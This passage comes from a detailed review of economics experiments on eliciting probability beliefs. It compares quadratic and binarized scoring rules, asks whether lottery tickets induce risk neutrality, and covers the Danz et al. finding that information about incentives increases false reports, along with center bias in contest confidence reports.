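|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 risk-averse | 9 | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| 31 risk-neutral | 12 | 10 | 23 | 26 |
| 17 risk-loving | 11 | 11 | 21 | 29 |
| All 120 | 10 | 13 | 24 | 22 |

Risk-averse subjects were clearly more accurate under the binarized rule, and their reports were further from 50%. For the other two groups, the differences between the rules could easily be due to chance, although with 17 risk-loving subjects only a very large difference would have been detectable. Across all subjects, the gap in accuracy is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (a 5% probability of arising by chance).

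The size of the gap among risk-averse subjects is also plausible. Under the quadratic rule, a player whose utility is the square root of the payment would report 90% as about 83% and 75% as about 69%, an average error of about 6 points. The risk-averse subjects made errors of 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule, or 6 points less. So paying in chances of a prize seems to have removed roughly the distortion it was designed to remove.

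When Erkal and colleagues instead compared each person's answers under the two rules, the order in which people faced the rules had a significant effect. This is a reason to trust the comparison between separate groups more.

### Why better than the quadratic rule does not mean honest

Risk aversion over money can't explain the remaining 9 points of error among risk-averse subjects, because the binarized rule offers only one prize. The risk-neutral subjects are even more puzzling, because they should have been honest under both rules but missed by 10 points under one and 12 under the other.

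Nearly all of this error was towards 50%. The four urns in the table had true probabilities 40 or 25 points away from 50%, so honest reports would have been 32.5 points away on average. Under the binarized rule, the actual reports were 24 points away on average, a shortfall of 8.5 points. The average error was 10 points, so the shortfall would have been much smaller if people had been as likely to overshoot as to undershoot.

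The binarized rule did not eliminate center bias in this experiment. Under the quadratic rule the shortfall was 10.5 points, 2 points more than under the binarized rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data support Erkal and colleagues' conclusion that the binarized rule is the more reliable method. But a researcher who took the reports at face value would still conclude that people were less sure than they had reason to be.

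Judging by subjects' own reports, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of this. Fewer than 5% disagreed with the statement that they clearly understood how their guess would determine their payoff. Lack of interest is a more plausible explanation. A 10-point error lowered the chance of winning the A$20 prize by one percentage point, which is worth 20 cents. Each urn question had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment, so the error cost a little over one cent on average.

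Comparing two rules shows only which one does better, and the quadratic rule is easy to outperform, since theory already predicts that it will do badly with risk-averse people. To find out whether a rule makes people report honestly, researchers have to compare reports with the true probability, or compare the rule with a method that creates no incentive to misreport.

### A belief formed from a glimpse

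In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) asked subjects at Georgia State University to estimate how many of the 100 balls in a bingo cage were red. An experimenter stood behind a divider and drew a ball numbered from 1 to 99, then put that many red balls in the cage and added white ones to make 100. The experimenter uncovered the cage in front of the whole room, spun it ten times and covered it again. Subjects then reported their estimates. One subject in each session was assigned to check that the experimenters followed the announced procedure.

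For 68 subjects, the quadratic rule determined a payment in dollars, up to $50. For another 70, it determined points, each worth a 1% chance of $50, which amounts to the binarized rule. Subjects answered only one paid question, so their reports could not depend on what they had earned or expected to earn elsewhere. The stakes were also much higher than in the Japanese and Australian experiments, where each question had only a small chance of counting. Here the question always counted, and a 10-point misreport cost 50 cents on average.

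Reports were 14.2 points from 50% on average in the group paid in dollars, and 18.7 points in the group paid in chances. The dollar group's reports were also further from the true share of red balls, at 15.2 points compared with 12.8. Both differences are in the direction theory predicts for risk-averse people, and both are statistically significant in one-sided tests, although the evidence for the first is weaker on a test that compares the whole distribution of reports.

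Unlike the errors with announced probabilities, the average error of 12.8 points may come partly from subjects misjudging what they saw. In one session the cage held 17 red balls, and the average report in the group paid in chances was about 31. Without one subject who reported 100, perhaps because they liked red, the average was 27. The group may have seen more red than there was, or they may have seen correctly and reported a higher chance than they believed, and the experiment can't show which. Harrison and colleagues suspect that red balls are more eye-catching than white ones.

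They tried to get around this by estimating what the group paid in dollars must have believed. They measured risk attitudes from the choices of other students at the same university and used them to correct the dollar reports. In one session, the average report was 59.7% in the dollar group and 65.8% in the group paid in chances. The correction raised the first figure to 62%, which closed a bit more than a third of the gap. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but each session had only about 17 people in each group, so a real gap of several points could have gone undetected. The correction also assumes that the two groups held the same beliefs on average.

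### Whether lottery tickets make people risk-neutral

The binarized rule depends on an older claim that people who earn chances to win a single prize act as if they were risk-neutral. Some economists have tested this claim without asking about beliefs.

In the best-known test, *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, 1995), people chose between lotteries and put a value on lotteries. One group earned money and the other earned tickets for a lottery with two possible prizes. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk-neutral behavior. The gap widened when people had easy access to each option's expected value and a measure of its spread, which should have made it easier to pick the option with the most tickets on average. Similarly, Danz and colleagues found that information about the binarized rule's incentives increases departures from honest reports.

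Few experimenters used tickets for some years after Selten and colleagues published their results in 1999. Defenders of the method argued that many tests of it were muddled. In auctions that used tickets, for example, an unexpected bid could come from risk attitudes or from a poor guess about the other bidders. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012), by the same Georgia State researchers, tested tickets with plain choices between lotteries. Subjects were generally risk-averse when playing for money, and tickets moved them significantly towards risk neutrality. This held whether subjects made a single choice or several, one of which counted for payment.

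Even when people shift towards risk neutrality, most may not reach it. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, counted how many people did. They gave 119 people at the University of Heidelberg two standard tests of risk attitudes, with tokens in place of money. Each token added 1% to the chance of winning 5 euros.

In one test, people chose among four coin flips. The best option paid 72 tokens for heads and 16 for tails, an average of 44. A safer option paid 52 or 28, an average of 40. Someone who wanted the best chance of winning the 5 euros should have taken the first, which gave a 44% overall chance rather than 40%, but only 34% of people did. In the other test, people worked through ten rows of paired lotteries, and a token maximizer would have switched from the safer to the riskier column after the fourth row. Only 17% did, while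 74% switched later, as risk-averse people do with money. Of the 110 people with usable answers to both tests, 11 made the token-maximizing choice in both.

These shares were similar to those in earlier experiments at the same laboratory that paid in money, where between 15% and 26% of people chose as if risk-neutral on the ten-row test. Oechssler and Sofianos concluded that tickets made no noticeable difference. *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), the later published version, also reports that fewer than half of participants behaved as if risk-neutral.

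The Heidelberg study has weaknesses too. It compared its subjects with people from earlier years instead of randomly assigning people to tokens or money, and its stakes were small. Picking the safer column in the fifth row lowered the chance of the prize by 3.5 percentage points, which is worth about 17 euro cents, and that row had only a 1 in 20 chance of counting. Small misreports under the binarized rule also lose people very little. But the three sets of results differ in the direction of the effect, so it isn't safe to assume that tickets make a given group of people risk-neutral.

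Tickets have done better in experiments on beliefs than in experiments on lottery choices. In all three comparisons with a quadratic rule that paid money, reports were more accurate with tickets. But a person reporting a probability has a natural number to write down, especially with an urn, and can reach the honest answer without weighing up any lotteries. Someone choosing between "72 or 16" and "52 or 28" has to weigh them up. So honest reports with urns may be weak evidence that people had become risk-neutral.

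Oechssler and Sofianos also mention an alternative that seems to work better, playing a chosen lottery many times and paying the average result. This doesn't help with a contest, because the player won or lost only once and there are no other results to average.

#### Where theory predicts no difference

Paying in lottery tickets could cause problems of its own, for example by confusing people. To test for this, researchers need a question on which risk attitudes hardly matter, so that theory predicts the same reports whether people are paid in tickets or money.

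In Hossain and Okui's earnings experiment in Hong Kong, 62 students made estimates over 40 rounds. The possible values were spread symmetrically around the mean, so even a risk-averse student should have reported the mean under the quadratic rule. The forecasts' average squared distance from the mean was 0.21 under the binarized rule and 0.23 under the quadratic rule, a difference that was not statistically significant.

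Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, ran a similar check with the bingo cage. They had 126 students spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the percentage of red balls, instead of giving one number. Ordinary risk aversion should flatten such a distribution too little to notice. The average percentage implied by the students' tokens was about 2 points higher with tickets than with dollars, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both checks suggest that paying in chances does not in itself make answers worse, at least among university students given careful instructions.

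### Lists and the crossover mechanism

There is little evidence that choice lists improve people's answers, though some economists expect people to find them easier than the crossover mechanism. Charles Holt and Angela Smith's 2016 experiment compared direct questions about the switching point with their two-stage menu. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) reports that neither that experiment nor a 2018 one by Burfurd and Wilkening found a significant difference between the list format and the direct one.

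Other laboratory studies have found few differences between methods, including one in which Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen compared several in a two-person game. In their review of such studies, Burdea and Woon conclude that paying with proper scoring rules gives beliefs that better predict what people go on to do but are no closer to the truth. Better prediction matters for studies of contests, where researchers measure confidence to explain who enters.

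Burdea and Woon compared three groups of people, paid by the crossover mechanism, the binarized rule or a flat fee. In December 2019 they recruited 470 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Under the crossover mechanism and the binarized rule, people could win a bonus of 40 cents on each question that counted. The flat fee was 20 cents for each group of questions. For the binarized rule, they used Wilson and Vespa's two draws instead of a formula. They told people that accurate reports gave the best chance of the bonus, but gave little numerical detail because of what Danz and colleagues had found.

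The crossover mechanism was the hardest to understand. On a five-point scale, participants rated its difficulty at 3.6, against 3.0 for the binarized rule and 2.4 for the flat fee. They answered 47% of its comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 73% for the binarized rule, though the questions were not identical. The crossover mechanism assumes less about people's preferences, but with only 40 cents at stake, its difficulty could easily matter more than that advantage.

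### Paying nothing for accuracy

The flat-fee group is the most useful comparison for judging honesty, because a flat fee gives people no incentive to move their reports towards 50% or away from it. Burdea and Woon asked all three groups about five physical events with known probabilities, such as the roll of a die. The average error was 11.3 points under both the flat fee and the binarized rule and 12.8 under the crossover mechanism, but the differences were not statistically significant. Between 54% and 62% of answers in each group were exactly right, although one of the five events was certain and another was impossible.

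Participants' answers were no better on average under the binarized rule than under a flat fee. They spent about two and a half minutes reading and answering questions about the binarized rule, compared with about one minute for the flat fee. The study wasn't large enough to rule out modest effects, and a true difference of about 3 points in either direction would be consistent with the data.

Individual differences mattered much more than the method of payment. Participants who did poorly on a short quiz about probabilities were 43 percentage points less likely to give the exact answer. Those who were attentive, good with numbers and had a college degree gave the exact answer 87% of the time for a flat fee, which left little room for incentives to help. Among people without a degree, both the binarized rule and the crossover mechanism made answers more accurate. Burdea and Woon caution that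 the differences by education may reflect other traits, such as income.

Incentives had a clearer effect when people had to form a belief. Participants also gave the chance that each of four statements was true, for example that West Virginia was part of the Confederacy. Under the binarized rule, the share of reports at exactly 50% was 8.5 percentage points lower than with the flat fee, and the share on the correct side of 50% was 8.8 points higher. If people had been avoiding 50% by picking a side at random, only about half of them would have picked the correct one, so the extra correct reports probably reflect some real thought or knowledge.

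The same thing happened when participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen stranger had judged each statement correctly, which is closer to the question players face in a contest. The share of reports at exactly 50% fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share on the correct side of 50% rose by 9. The crossover mechanism had weaker effects on both kinds of question. Paying for accuracy seems to have had a larger effect on beliefs that people had to think through than on probabilities they could calculate.

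Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and the crossover mechanism with reports that were not paid for accuracy, using only questions with induced probabilities. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than the reports not paid for accuracy. The crossover mechanism also increased errors, but by less.

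Skill with probabilities reduced errors under the crossover mechanism but not under the binarized rule. This suggests that trouble with percentages was not the main cause of errors under the binarized rule. Something about the rule itself, or how people respond to it, seems to be at fault. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a 190 Research Blog post from the research center that issued the paper, participants who found the crossover mechanism difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, but this did not happen under the binarized rule.

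Unpaid reports have an advantage in these experiments because nobody has a reason to lie about the chance of rolling a three, so removing the incentive for honesty does little harm. They lose this advantage when people are asked whether they won a contest, because people have reasons to lie about that, such as modesty.

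## Experiments that vary what people are told about the incentives

Comparing paid with unpaid reports changes two things at once, because the paid group has money at stake and also has to understand a payment rule. To test whether the binarized rule itself affects reports, an experimenter can pay everyone by the same rule and vary only how much they are told about it. If the incentives encourage honesty, the people who know most about them should report most honestly.

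Danz and colleagues turned this idea into a requirement, which they call behavioral incentive compatibility. Ordinary incentive compatibility is a matter of proof, whereas behavioral incentive compatibility depends on what people actually do when they see the incentives. Danz and colleagues propose two conditions for it:

- Telling people about the incentives makes their reports more honest.
- When people choose directly among the incentives, without any question about probabilities, most of them pick the option that theory predicts.

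Both conditions are weak, since a rule could satisfy them even if a large minority of people misreported.

### Two urns and an $8 prize

To test the first condition, Danz and colleagues recruited 299 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, in five groups of about 60. In each of ten periods, participants saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen. Each held five balls, colored red or blue, with more red balls in the red urn. The experimenters picked one urn at random and announced the chance that it was red, which was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten. Participants used a slider to state the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the chosen urn was red. They answered again after seeing the color of a ball from that urn, and once more after seeing a second ball.

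The first answer is the cleanest test because the correct number was on the screen, so anyone who understood the question and wanted the prize should have copied it. Danz and colleagues call any other first answer a false report, though they don't mean that the participant lied.

All five groups could win $8 under the binarized scoring rule, and all read that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. One group also received full information about the payments. Its instructions described the two random draws of Wilson and Vespa's version. As participants moved the slider, the screen showed their chance of winning the prize for each urn. For a report of 30%, the chance was 51% if the urn was red and 91% if it was blue. After each period, they learned which urn it was and what chance each of their three answers had earned.

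In this group, 41.5% of first answers were false reports, and 85% of participants gave at least one. The rate of false reports did not fall over the ten periods. When the stated chance was 50%, about a quarter of the answers were false, compared with 53% at the other stated chances. The average false report was 17 percentage points off, so slider errors can't explain most of them.

When the stated chance was not 50%, false reports lay between the stated chance and 50%, or exactly at 50%, in 54% of cases. Another 33% lay between the stated chance and the nearer end of the scale, and the rest were on the wrong side of 50%. Random slips would, if anything, have landed more often toward the nearer end, because there was slightly more room on that side on average.

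In *Online Appendices to: Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) estimated that this center bias moved reports toward 50% by an average of about 9 points when the stated chance was 20% or 80%, and 3 points when it was 30% or 70%. The player who takes square roots of chances without reducing them would miss by 6 and 5 points, respectively. The averages are about the size predicted for such a player, but few individuals behaved like one. Most either reported the stated chance exactly or missed it by a lot.

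### Less information, and a calculator

The other four groups faced the same urns, prize and payment rule, but they received different information:

- The calculator group had everything the full-information group had, plus a calculator on the screen. Participants typed in their true belief and saw the overall chance of the prize for each possible report.
- The no-numbers group read only that accurate answers gave the best chance of the $8. They could ask for the details at the end, and one of the 60 did.
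- The description group also read the short account of the two random draws, but never saw any chances of winning.
- The feedback group started with the same information as the no-numbers group, but learned after each period what chances their answers had earned.

The table gives the percentage of first answers that were false reports. For stated chances other than 50%, the last two columns split the false reports by direction, leaving out those on the wrong side of 50%.

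| Group | All first answers | Off by more than 5 points | Stated chance 50% | Other stated chances | Other chances: towards 50% | Other chances: towards the nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5 | 31.2 | 25 | 53 | 28 | 17 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 22.7 | 22 | 40 | 17 | 16 |
| No numbers | 21.7 | 16.2 | 24 | 20 | 6 | 11 |
| Description | 24.5 | 18.2 | 20 | 28 | 11 | 13 |
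| Feedback, periods 1 and 2 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 24 | 20 | 3 | 15 |
| Feedback, periods 9 and 10 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 26 | 41 | 9 | 28 |

Participants who knew the least about the payments were the most accurate. Half of the no-numbers group copied the stated chance correctly in all ten periods, compared with 15% of the full-information group. Both groups had the same financial reason to be honest, so knowledge of the payments seems to have caused the extra false reports. Counting errors of up to 5 points as correct lowers the rate of false reports by about a quarter in both groups, but the full-information group still has almost twice as many as the no-numbers group.

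The groups barely differed when the stated chance was 50%. About one answer in four or five was wrong in each, which may reflect boredom, hunches or confusion. The groups differed at the other stated chances, where moving a report towards 50% makes the two possible chances of winning more equal.

The calculator lowered the rate of false reports by 13 percentage points at stated chances other than 50%, a difference that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The remaining false reports were as likely to be too extreme as too close to 50%.

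#### What the feedback group learned

Each group had its own three sessions, so something unusual in one session could in principle explain part of a difference between groups. The feedback group provides a check on this, because the same people received more information over time. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two periods to 34.2% in the last two, and it caught up with the full-information group's share within four periods.

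Feedback on the payments made people less accurate, mostly by making their reports too extreme. At stated chances other than 50%, reports that were too extreme rose from 15% to 28% of answers, while reports that were too close to 50% rose from 3% to 9%. Danz and colleagues describe the change as growing center bias, but that description does not fit their own breakdown well.

The feedback may be one reason. After each period, people see a higher chance of the prize the closer their answer was to what happened. The likelier urn is usually the one picked, so the feedback usually favors extreme answers. The full-information group received the same feedback, but its members also saw both possible chances while choosing, which made it harder to ignore what would happen if the less likely urn was picked.

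#### A description without numbers

The verbal description did little harm. The description group gave slightly more false reports than the no-numbers group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The description group's errors did not lean towards 50%, and its false reports became somewhat rarer over the ten periods.

A participant who knew some mathematics could have calculated every chance of winning from the description, so this group had access to much of the information that seemed to mislead the full-information group. Danz and colleagues think that few participants probably understood the incentives from the description. If so, it was harmless because most people learned nothing they could use from it.

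### Why people who saw the payments misreported

Danz and colleagues consider three causes. The task itself may confuse some people, some may fail to combine the two chances of winning into one, and others may respond to another feature of the incentives, such as the opportunity to hedge.

Danz and colleagues compare the groups to estimate how much each cause contributes to false reports when the stated chance isn't 50%. In those cases, 52.8% of reports were false in the full-information group and 20.3% in the no-numbers group. They therefore attribute 38% of the false reports to the task itself and the other 62% to the incentives. The calculator, which reduces the lotteries for people, lowered the rate to 39.8%, so they attribute about 25% of the false reports to a failure to reduce lotteries and the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives.

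The estimate of how many false reports come from the incentives rather than the task is fairly reliable, but the breakdown of causes within the incentives is much less certain. With about 60 people in each group, the calculator's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 26 percentage points, so failure to reduce lotteries could explain between none and half of the false reports.

The calculator also isolates this cause imperfectly. Participants had to type in their true belief before using it, which may have encouraged honesty for reasons unrelated to lotteries. But some participants may not have understood it. After the urn questions, everyone took a cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Higher scorers gave fewer false reports in the calculator group, but scores made no difference in the full-information or no-numbers groups. If only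 the better reasoners benefited from the calculator, the estimate of 25% is too low.

#### Hedging

A hedger accepts a slightly lower chance of the prize in the likely case for a much higher chance in the unlikely one. Suppose someone knows that the chance of the red urn is 80% but reports 70%. Their chance of the prize rises by 15 percentage points if the urn is not red and falls by 5 points if it is. Because red is four times as likely, their overall chance falls by one point.

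The temptation to report a number closer to 50% grows as people become more certain. Someone who is 99% sure and reports 89% raises their chance of winning the prize from 2% to 21% if they are wrong, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if they are right. This fits the finding that the pull towards 50% was stronger at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%.

In a survey afterwards, some participants described doing this. One kept to about 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn it was, and wrote, "When I felt daring, I would move my guesses a little bit". Another wrote that leaving both chances at 75% was the best way to make the most money. That is false at any stated chance other than 50%, so this participant seems to have misjudged the overall chance of winning rather than given up some of it for safety. The reports alone do not distinguish these two mistakes.

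The 75% chance is also less safe than it looks, because a participant who reports 50% still ends up with either $8 or nothing, and gets nothing more often than an honest participant does.

#### Risk attitudes and small stakes

Risk aversion over money does not seem to cause the false reports. Danz and colleagues measured it with lists of choices between sure sums and lotteries. Risk-averse participants were no more likely than others to give false reports or to shift them towards 50%. Theory predicts this, because the rule has only one prize.

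Small stakes probably played a part. Each first answer had a 1 in 15 chance of counting for payment. A false report that was 17 points off lowered the chance of the prize by less than 3 percentage points, worth about 22 cents if the answer counted and 1.5 cents on average. Participants therefore lost almost nothing on average by hedging or following a hunch. All five groups faced the same stakes, so the stakes can't explain why the groups differed.

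### Choosing among the bare lotteries

The second condition concerns the incentives alone, with no question about beliefs. Danz and colleagues tested it on 162 people at the end of an unrelated experiment on contributions to public goods. Each person chose one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket, each with a stated chance of winning $8. The first pair offered a 100% chance on the red ticket and 0% on the blue one, the second 99% and 19%, and so on to 0% and 100%.

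A random draw then decided which of the two tickets would count. Participants knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in the other. A person faces these same choices under the binarized scoring rule when they believe an event has a 20% or 30% chance and can report only multiples of 10%.

With a 20% chance of red, the best pair has 36% on the red ticket and 96% on the blue one, for an overall chance of winning of 84%. About 51% of people chose a pair with more equal chances, as equal as 75% on both tickets, and 20% chose a more lopsided pair, so at most 30% chose the best one. With a 30% chance of red, 38% of people chose a more equal pair and 19% chose a more lopsided one, so at most 43% chose the best pair.

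Most people therefore did not pick the option the theory assumes they will pick. They had no belief to form or report, so doubts about the urns or embarrassment about the answer can't explain their choices. The pull towards more equal chances appears even when people are only choosing between lotteries.

The test is harsh in that nobody told these participants which pair was best, whereas the urn groups had all read that accurate answers gave them the largest chance of the prize. The participants' choices here were also more scattered than the urn groups' reports. A question about probability gives people an obvious number to write down, and many write it down without thinking about lotteries, which probably prevents some of the errors that the binarized rule's incentives would otherwise cause.

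Most of these participants chose wrongly even on a coarse grid with only eleven options. A ten-point grid makes the smallest mistake much more expensive than a scale of single points does, but picking the pair next to the best one still lowered the chance of the $8 by only one percentage point. That is worth 4 cents on average, since only one of the two decisions counted.

### The quadratic rule and later checks

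Information about the incentives can also do harm when the payment is money rather than chances of a prize. Danz and colleagues ran the urn task online under the quadratic scoring rule, with 60 people who saw the payments and 60 who did not. When the stated chance was not 50%, 39.2% of the answers were false reports with the information and 25.6% without it.

Risk aversion is the standard explanation for center bias under the quadratic rule, but measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported here either. Danz and colleagues don't rule out risk aversion, since measures of it are noisy. But the same habit may lead people to hedge between large and small payments and between large and small chances of winning.

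Information about the incentives seems to have done less harm under the quadratic rule, where it raised the share of false reports by 14 percentage points, compared with 33 under the binarized rule. This doesn't show that the quadratic rule is better, because one experiment took place online and the other in a laboratory. The comparison is also based on how many people misreported, while the experiments by Hossain and Okui and by Erkal and colleagues, which favored the binarized rule, measured how far off the reports were.

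#### Reanalysis and new data

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) independently reanalyzed the Pittsburgh laboratory's urn data for the Institute for Replication in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*. They confirm the center bias and report that it survives their robustness checks. This makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely. The reanalysis uses data from the same participants, so it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

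In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review experimental tests of whether people respond to incentives as designers intend. They distinguish indirect tests, which look at behavior within a mechanism, from direct tests, which look at how people respond to its incentives. The comparison of urn groups is an indirect test, and the choice among lottery pairs is a direct one. They conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs fail, and that their incentives discourage honest reports.

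The review is broader, but it is not independent evidence about the urns, because its data package, *Data and Code for: Evaluating behavioral incentive compatibility*, lists the 2022 experiment and the one by Erkal and colleagues among its sources.

Studies with new participants point in the same direction, though they compare payment rules rather than levels of information. In an online study, Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that participants with better probability skills did not make fewer errors under the binarized rule. Similarly, in the Pittsburgh experiment, scores on the cognitive reflection test did not predict false reports in the full-information group. Burdea and Woon told their participants little about the numbers and found that reports were no less accurate under the rule than under a flat fee, as one would expect if seeing the numbers causes the errors.

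Danz and colleagues examined 31 published and unpublished studies that used the binarized rule. Among those where they could tell, about 70% gave participants some numerical information about the payments, and 62% gave at least two examples. With two examples, a participant can see what they would gain and lose by shading a report towards 50%. Choi and colleagues' slides gave only one example, but it showed how badly a confident report might turn out.

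### Whether copying a number reveals a belief

A critic could object that the urn task measures obedience more than honesty, because the experimenters show people a number on the screen and then ask for it. People who copy the number may not have thought about the chance at all, and those who enter something else may think the experimenters want more than copying.

A related problem is that incentives can do little to improve reports in any experiment with announced chances. The no-numbers group was already right almost four times in five. Information about the incentives could hardly improve on that, but it could easily distract people. The comparison would be fairer with beliefs that take effort to form or that people would rather not admit.

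The second and third answers in each period address part of this objection. After seeing a ball, participants had to combine its color with the stated chance, and the screen did not show the result. Excluding cases where the ball left no uncertainty, they gave exactly the answer that follows from probability theory only 7% of the time. Danz and colleagues therefore counted answers more than 15 points away from that answer. These made up 33% of answers in the full-information group and between 25% and 28% in most of the others.

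The pull towards 50% appeared here too. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, the full-information group answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% in the no-numbers group. The payments therefore also distorted answers that people had to work out, and did not make those answers more accurate overall. Estimates about an urn give people no reason to feel proud or ashamed, but Danz and colleagues also ran the comparison in a contest, where confidence is personal.

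#### When people doubt the stated chance

People may not believe a chance they are told, even when it is stated clearly. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), 379 people in Jena, Germany, bid in an auction against a computer. They knew that the computer's bid was equally likely to be any number in a range, and had to pass a test on this before they started. They then divided 100 percentage points among five equal parts of the range to show how likely they thought the computer's bid was to fall in each.

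The right answer was 20 in each part, but more than 72% of participants answered something else. Most put too much weight on the middle. In the basic version, the average answers were 12, 22, 30, 24 and 12.

Their payment followed the quadratic rule, but they did not see the formula. They read that it was complicated and that truthful answers would maximize their expected earnings. Only two people asked to see it. Crosetto and colleagues argue that neither faulty incentives nor hedging explains the pattern. People's answers were correlated with their bids, which suggests that at least some of them really expected a bid near the middle.

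This resembles center bias but is a different phenomenon. People who hedge between two urns move towards 50%, which spreads the probability evenly. When a range is divided into five parts, the even spread is 20 in each. That is both the safest answer and the correct one, but Crosetto and colleagues' participants moved away from it. So hedging can't explain their answers, and an attraction to the middle of a range of bids doesn't by itself explain why people with two urns report 50%.

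Psychologists have long known of a more general version, in which people underestimate the length of long lines and overestimate the length of short ones. A habit like that could pull reported probabilities towards 50% under any payment rule, but it should then have affected the no-numbers group as much as the full-information group. Reports in the no-numbers group were on average less than 2 points too close to 50%, even when the stated chance was 20% or 80%.

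Crosetto and colleagues' finding weakens the label "false report", since a participant who answers 60% after reading 70% may have a hunch about this particular urn. In the full-information group, 70% of participants agreed that they had always given their most accurate guess, although only 15% had copied the stated chance every time. Some of them probably misremembered their answers or described them too favorably, and the statement also covered the harder second and third answers. But others may have reported what they believed.

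Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, stress that testing whether a rule elicits honest beliefs requires knowing the true beliefs. As the title indicates, they approach the problem through the chat of people who answer in teams. When a person answers alone, the experimenter can only use the stated chance as a best guess at what the person believes. The comparison between groups is still valid, because hunches about urns should be as common among people who see the payments as among people who don't. But the absolute rates are less reliable, since the 22% of reports counted as false in the no-numbers group may include many honest ones.

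### Keeping the payments secret

The simplest response to these results is to stop showing people the numbers. The experimenter can still truthfully say that honest answers give the best chance of the prize, and the no-numbers group produced the most accurate reports of the five. Danz and colleagues acknowledge that this produces better data, but they are uneasy about it because economists pay for answers so that the payment will influence what people report, and a rule that works best when nobody understands it doesn't have that effect.

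If participants don't know how their report affects their chance of winning, they are responding to the experimenter's advice, not to the rule. The same advice would probably work about as well with a badly designed rule, although it would then be untrue. A strictly proper rule therefore serves mainly to make the advice true, which has some value, particularly in laboratories where the same students return and learn whether they can trust what they read.

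Participants in the feedback group started out as accurate as those in the no-numbers group, but lost that advantage within a few periods just by learning what their answers had earned. An experimenter who wants to hide the numbers in a long session therefore also has to withhold the results. Advice alone also doesn't guarantee that people report what they have read, as the auction in Jena shows.

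Danz and colleagues suggest that a researcher who needs to know only which outcome a person thinks more likely could ask them to name it and award the prize if they are right. Someone who believes 80% then has an 80% chance of winning with an honest answer and a 20% chance with a dishonest one, a difference of 60 percentage points. Under the binarized rule, shading a report from 80% to 70% lowers the chance of winning by one point. The person also can't hedge, because there is no answer in between.

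The same approach works when a theory's prediction depends on whether a belief is above a particular cutoff. If a player should change strategy once the chance that an opponent makes a certain move exceeds 30%, the researcher can ask only whether the player's belief is above or below 30%. The researcher won't learn how far the belief is from 30%, but Danz and colleagues question whether most people's beliefs are that precise.

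## Experiments on people's own chance of winning

When an experimenter asks players for their chance of having beaten a stranger at counting zeros, nobody can show them the right answer. Players know their own score but have only a vague idea of the stranger's, and the experimenter knows both scores but not what the players believe. The experimenter can, however, change a player's real chance at random and see whether the reports change with it, or ask similar players the same question under different instructions.

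### Reports that follow a random bonus

In the Korean contest, the random bonus of up to 10 points helped only the player, because the partner competed with an earlier score and no bonus. A larger bonus therefore raised the player's chance of winning without changing their skill. In the August 2026 version of the study, Choi and colleagues estimate that each bonus point raised the reported chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points, or about 25 percentage points for the full bonus. The estimate stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 when they allowed for risk attitudes, earlier scores and a reasoning test. Each additional table solved in the earlier contest round was associated with an increase of 2.4 percentage points, which makes sense because a solved table and a bonus point count equally towards a win.

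People who clicked at random or always chose 50% would not have produced this pattern, so the reports contain information about how likely people thought they were to win.

People may still misreport their beliefs. Suppose each bonus point raises beliefs by 3.4 percentage points, and everyone reports a number a quarter of the way from their belief to 50%. Reports then rise by 2.55 percentage points per bonus point, the same as if beliefs had risen by 2.55 points and everyone had reported honestly. A researcher can't tell these cases apart without knowing how much beliefs rose, which is what the question was meant to find out.

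The average reports raise the same difficulty. The last row of the table gives each group's real chance of winning, which is its average report plus the amount by which the group underestimated itself.

| | North Korean refugees | Born in South Korea | Korean-Chinese immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 191 | 193 | 72 |
| Tables solved in the contest round | 11.4 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
| Chose the contest | 45% | 65% | 63% |
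| Average reported chance of winning | 60% | 78% | 75% |
| Shortfall against the real chance | 11.9 points | 4.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Real chance of winning | 72% | 83% | 83% |

The real chances were well above 50% because only the player had a bonus. The refugees' real chance was 11 percentage points below the southerners', but their reported chance was 18 points below. An equal pull towards 50% in every group can't explain this wider gap, because it would bring the groups closer together.

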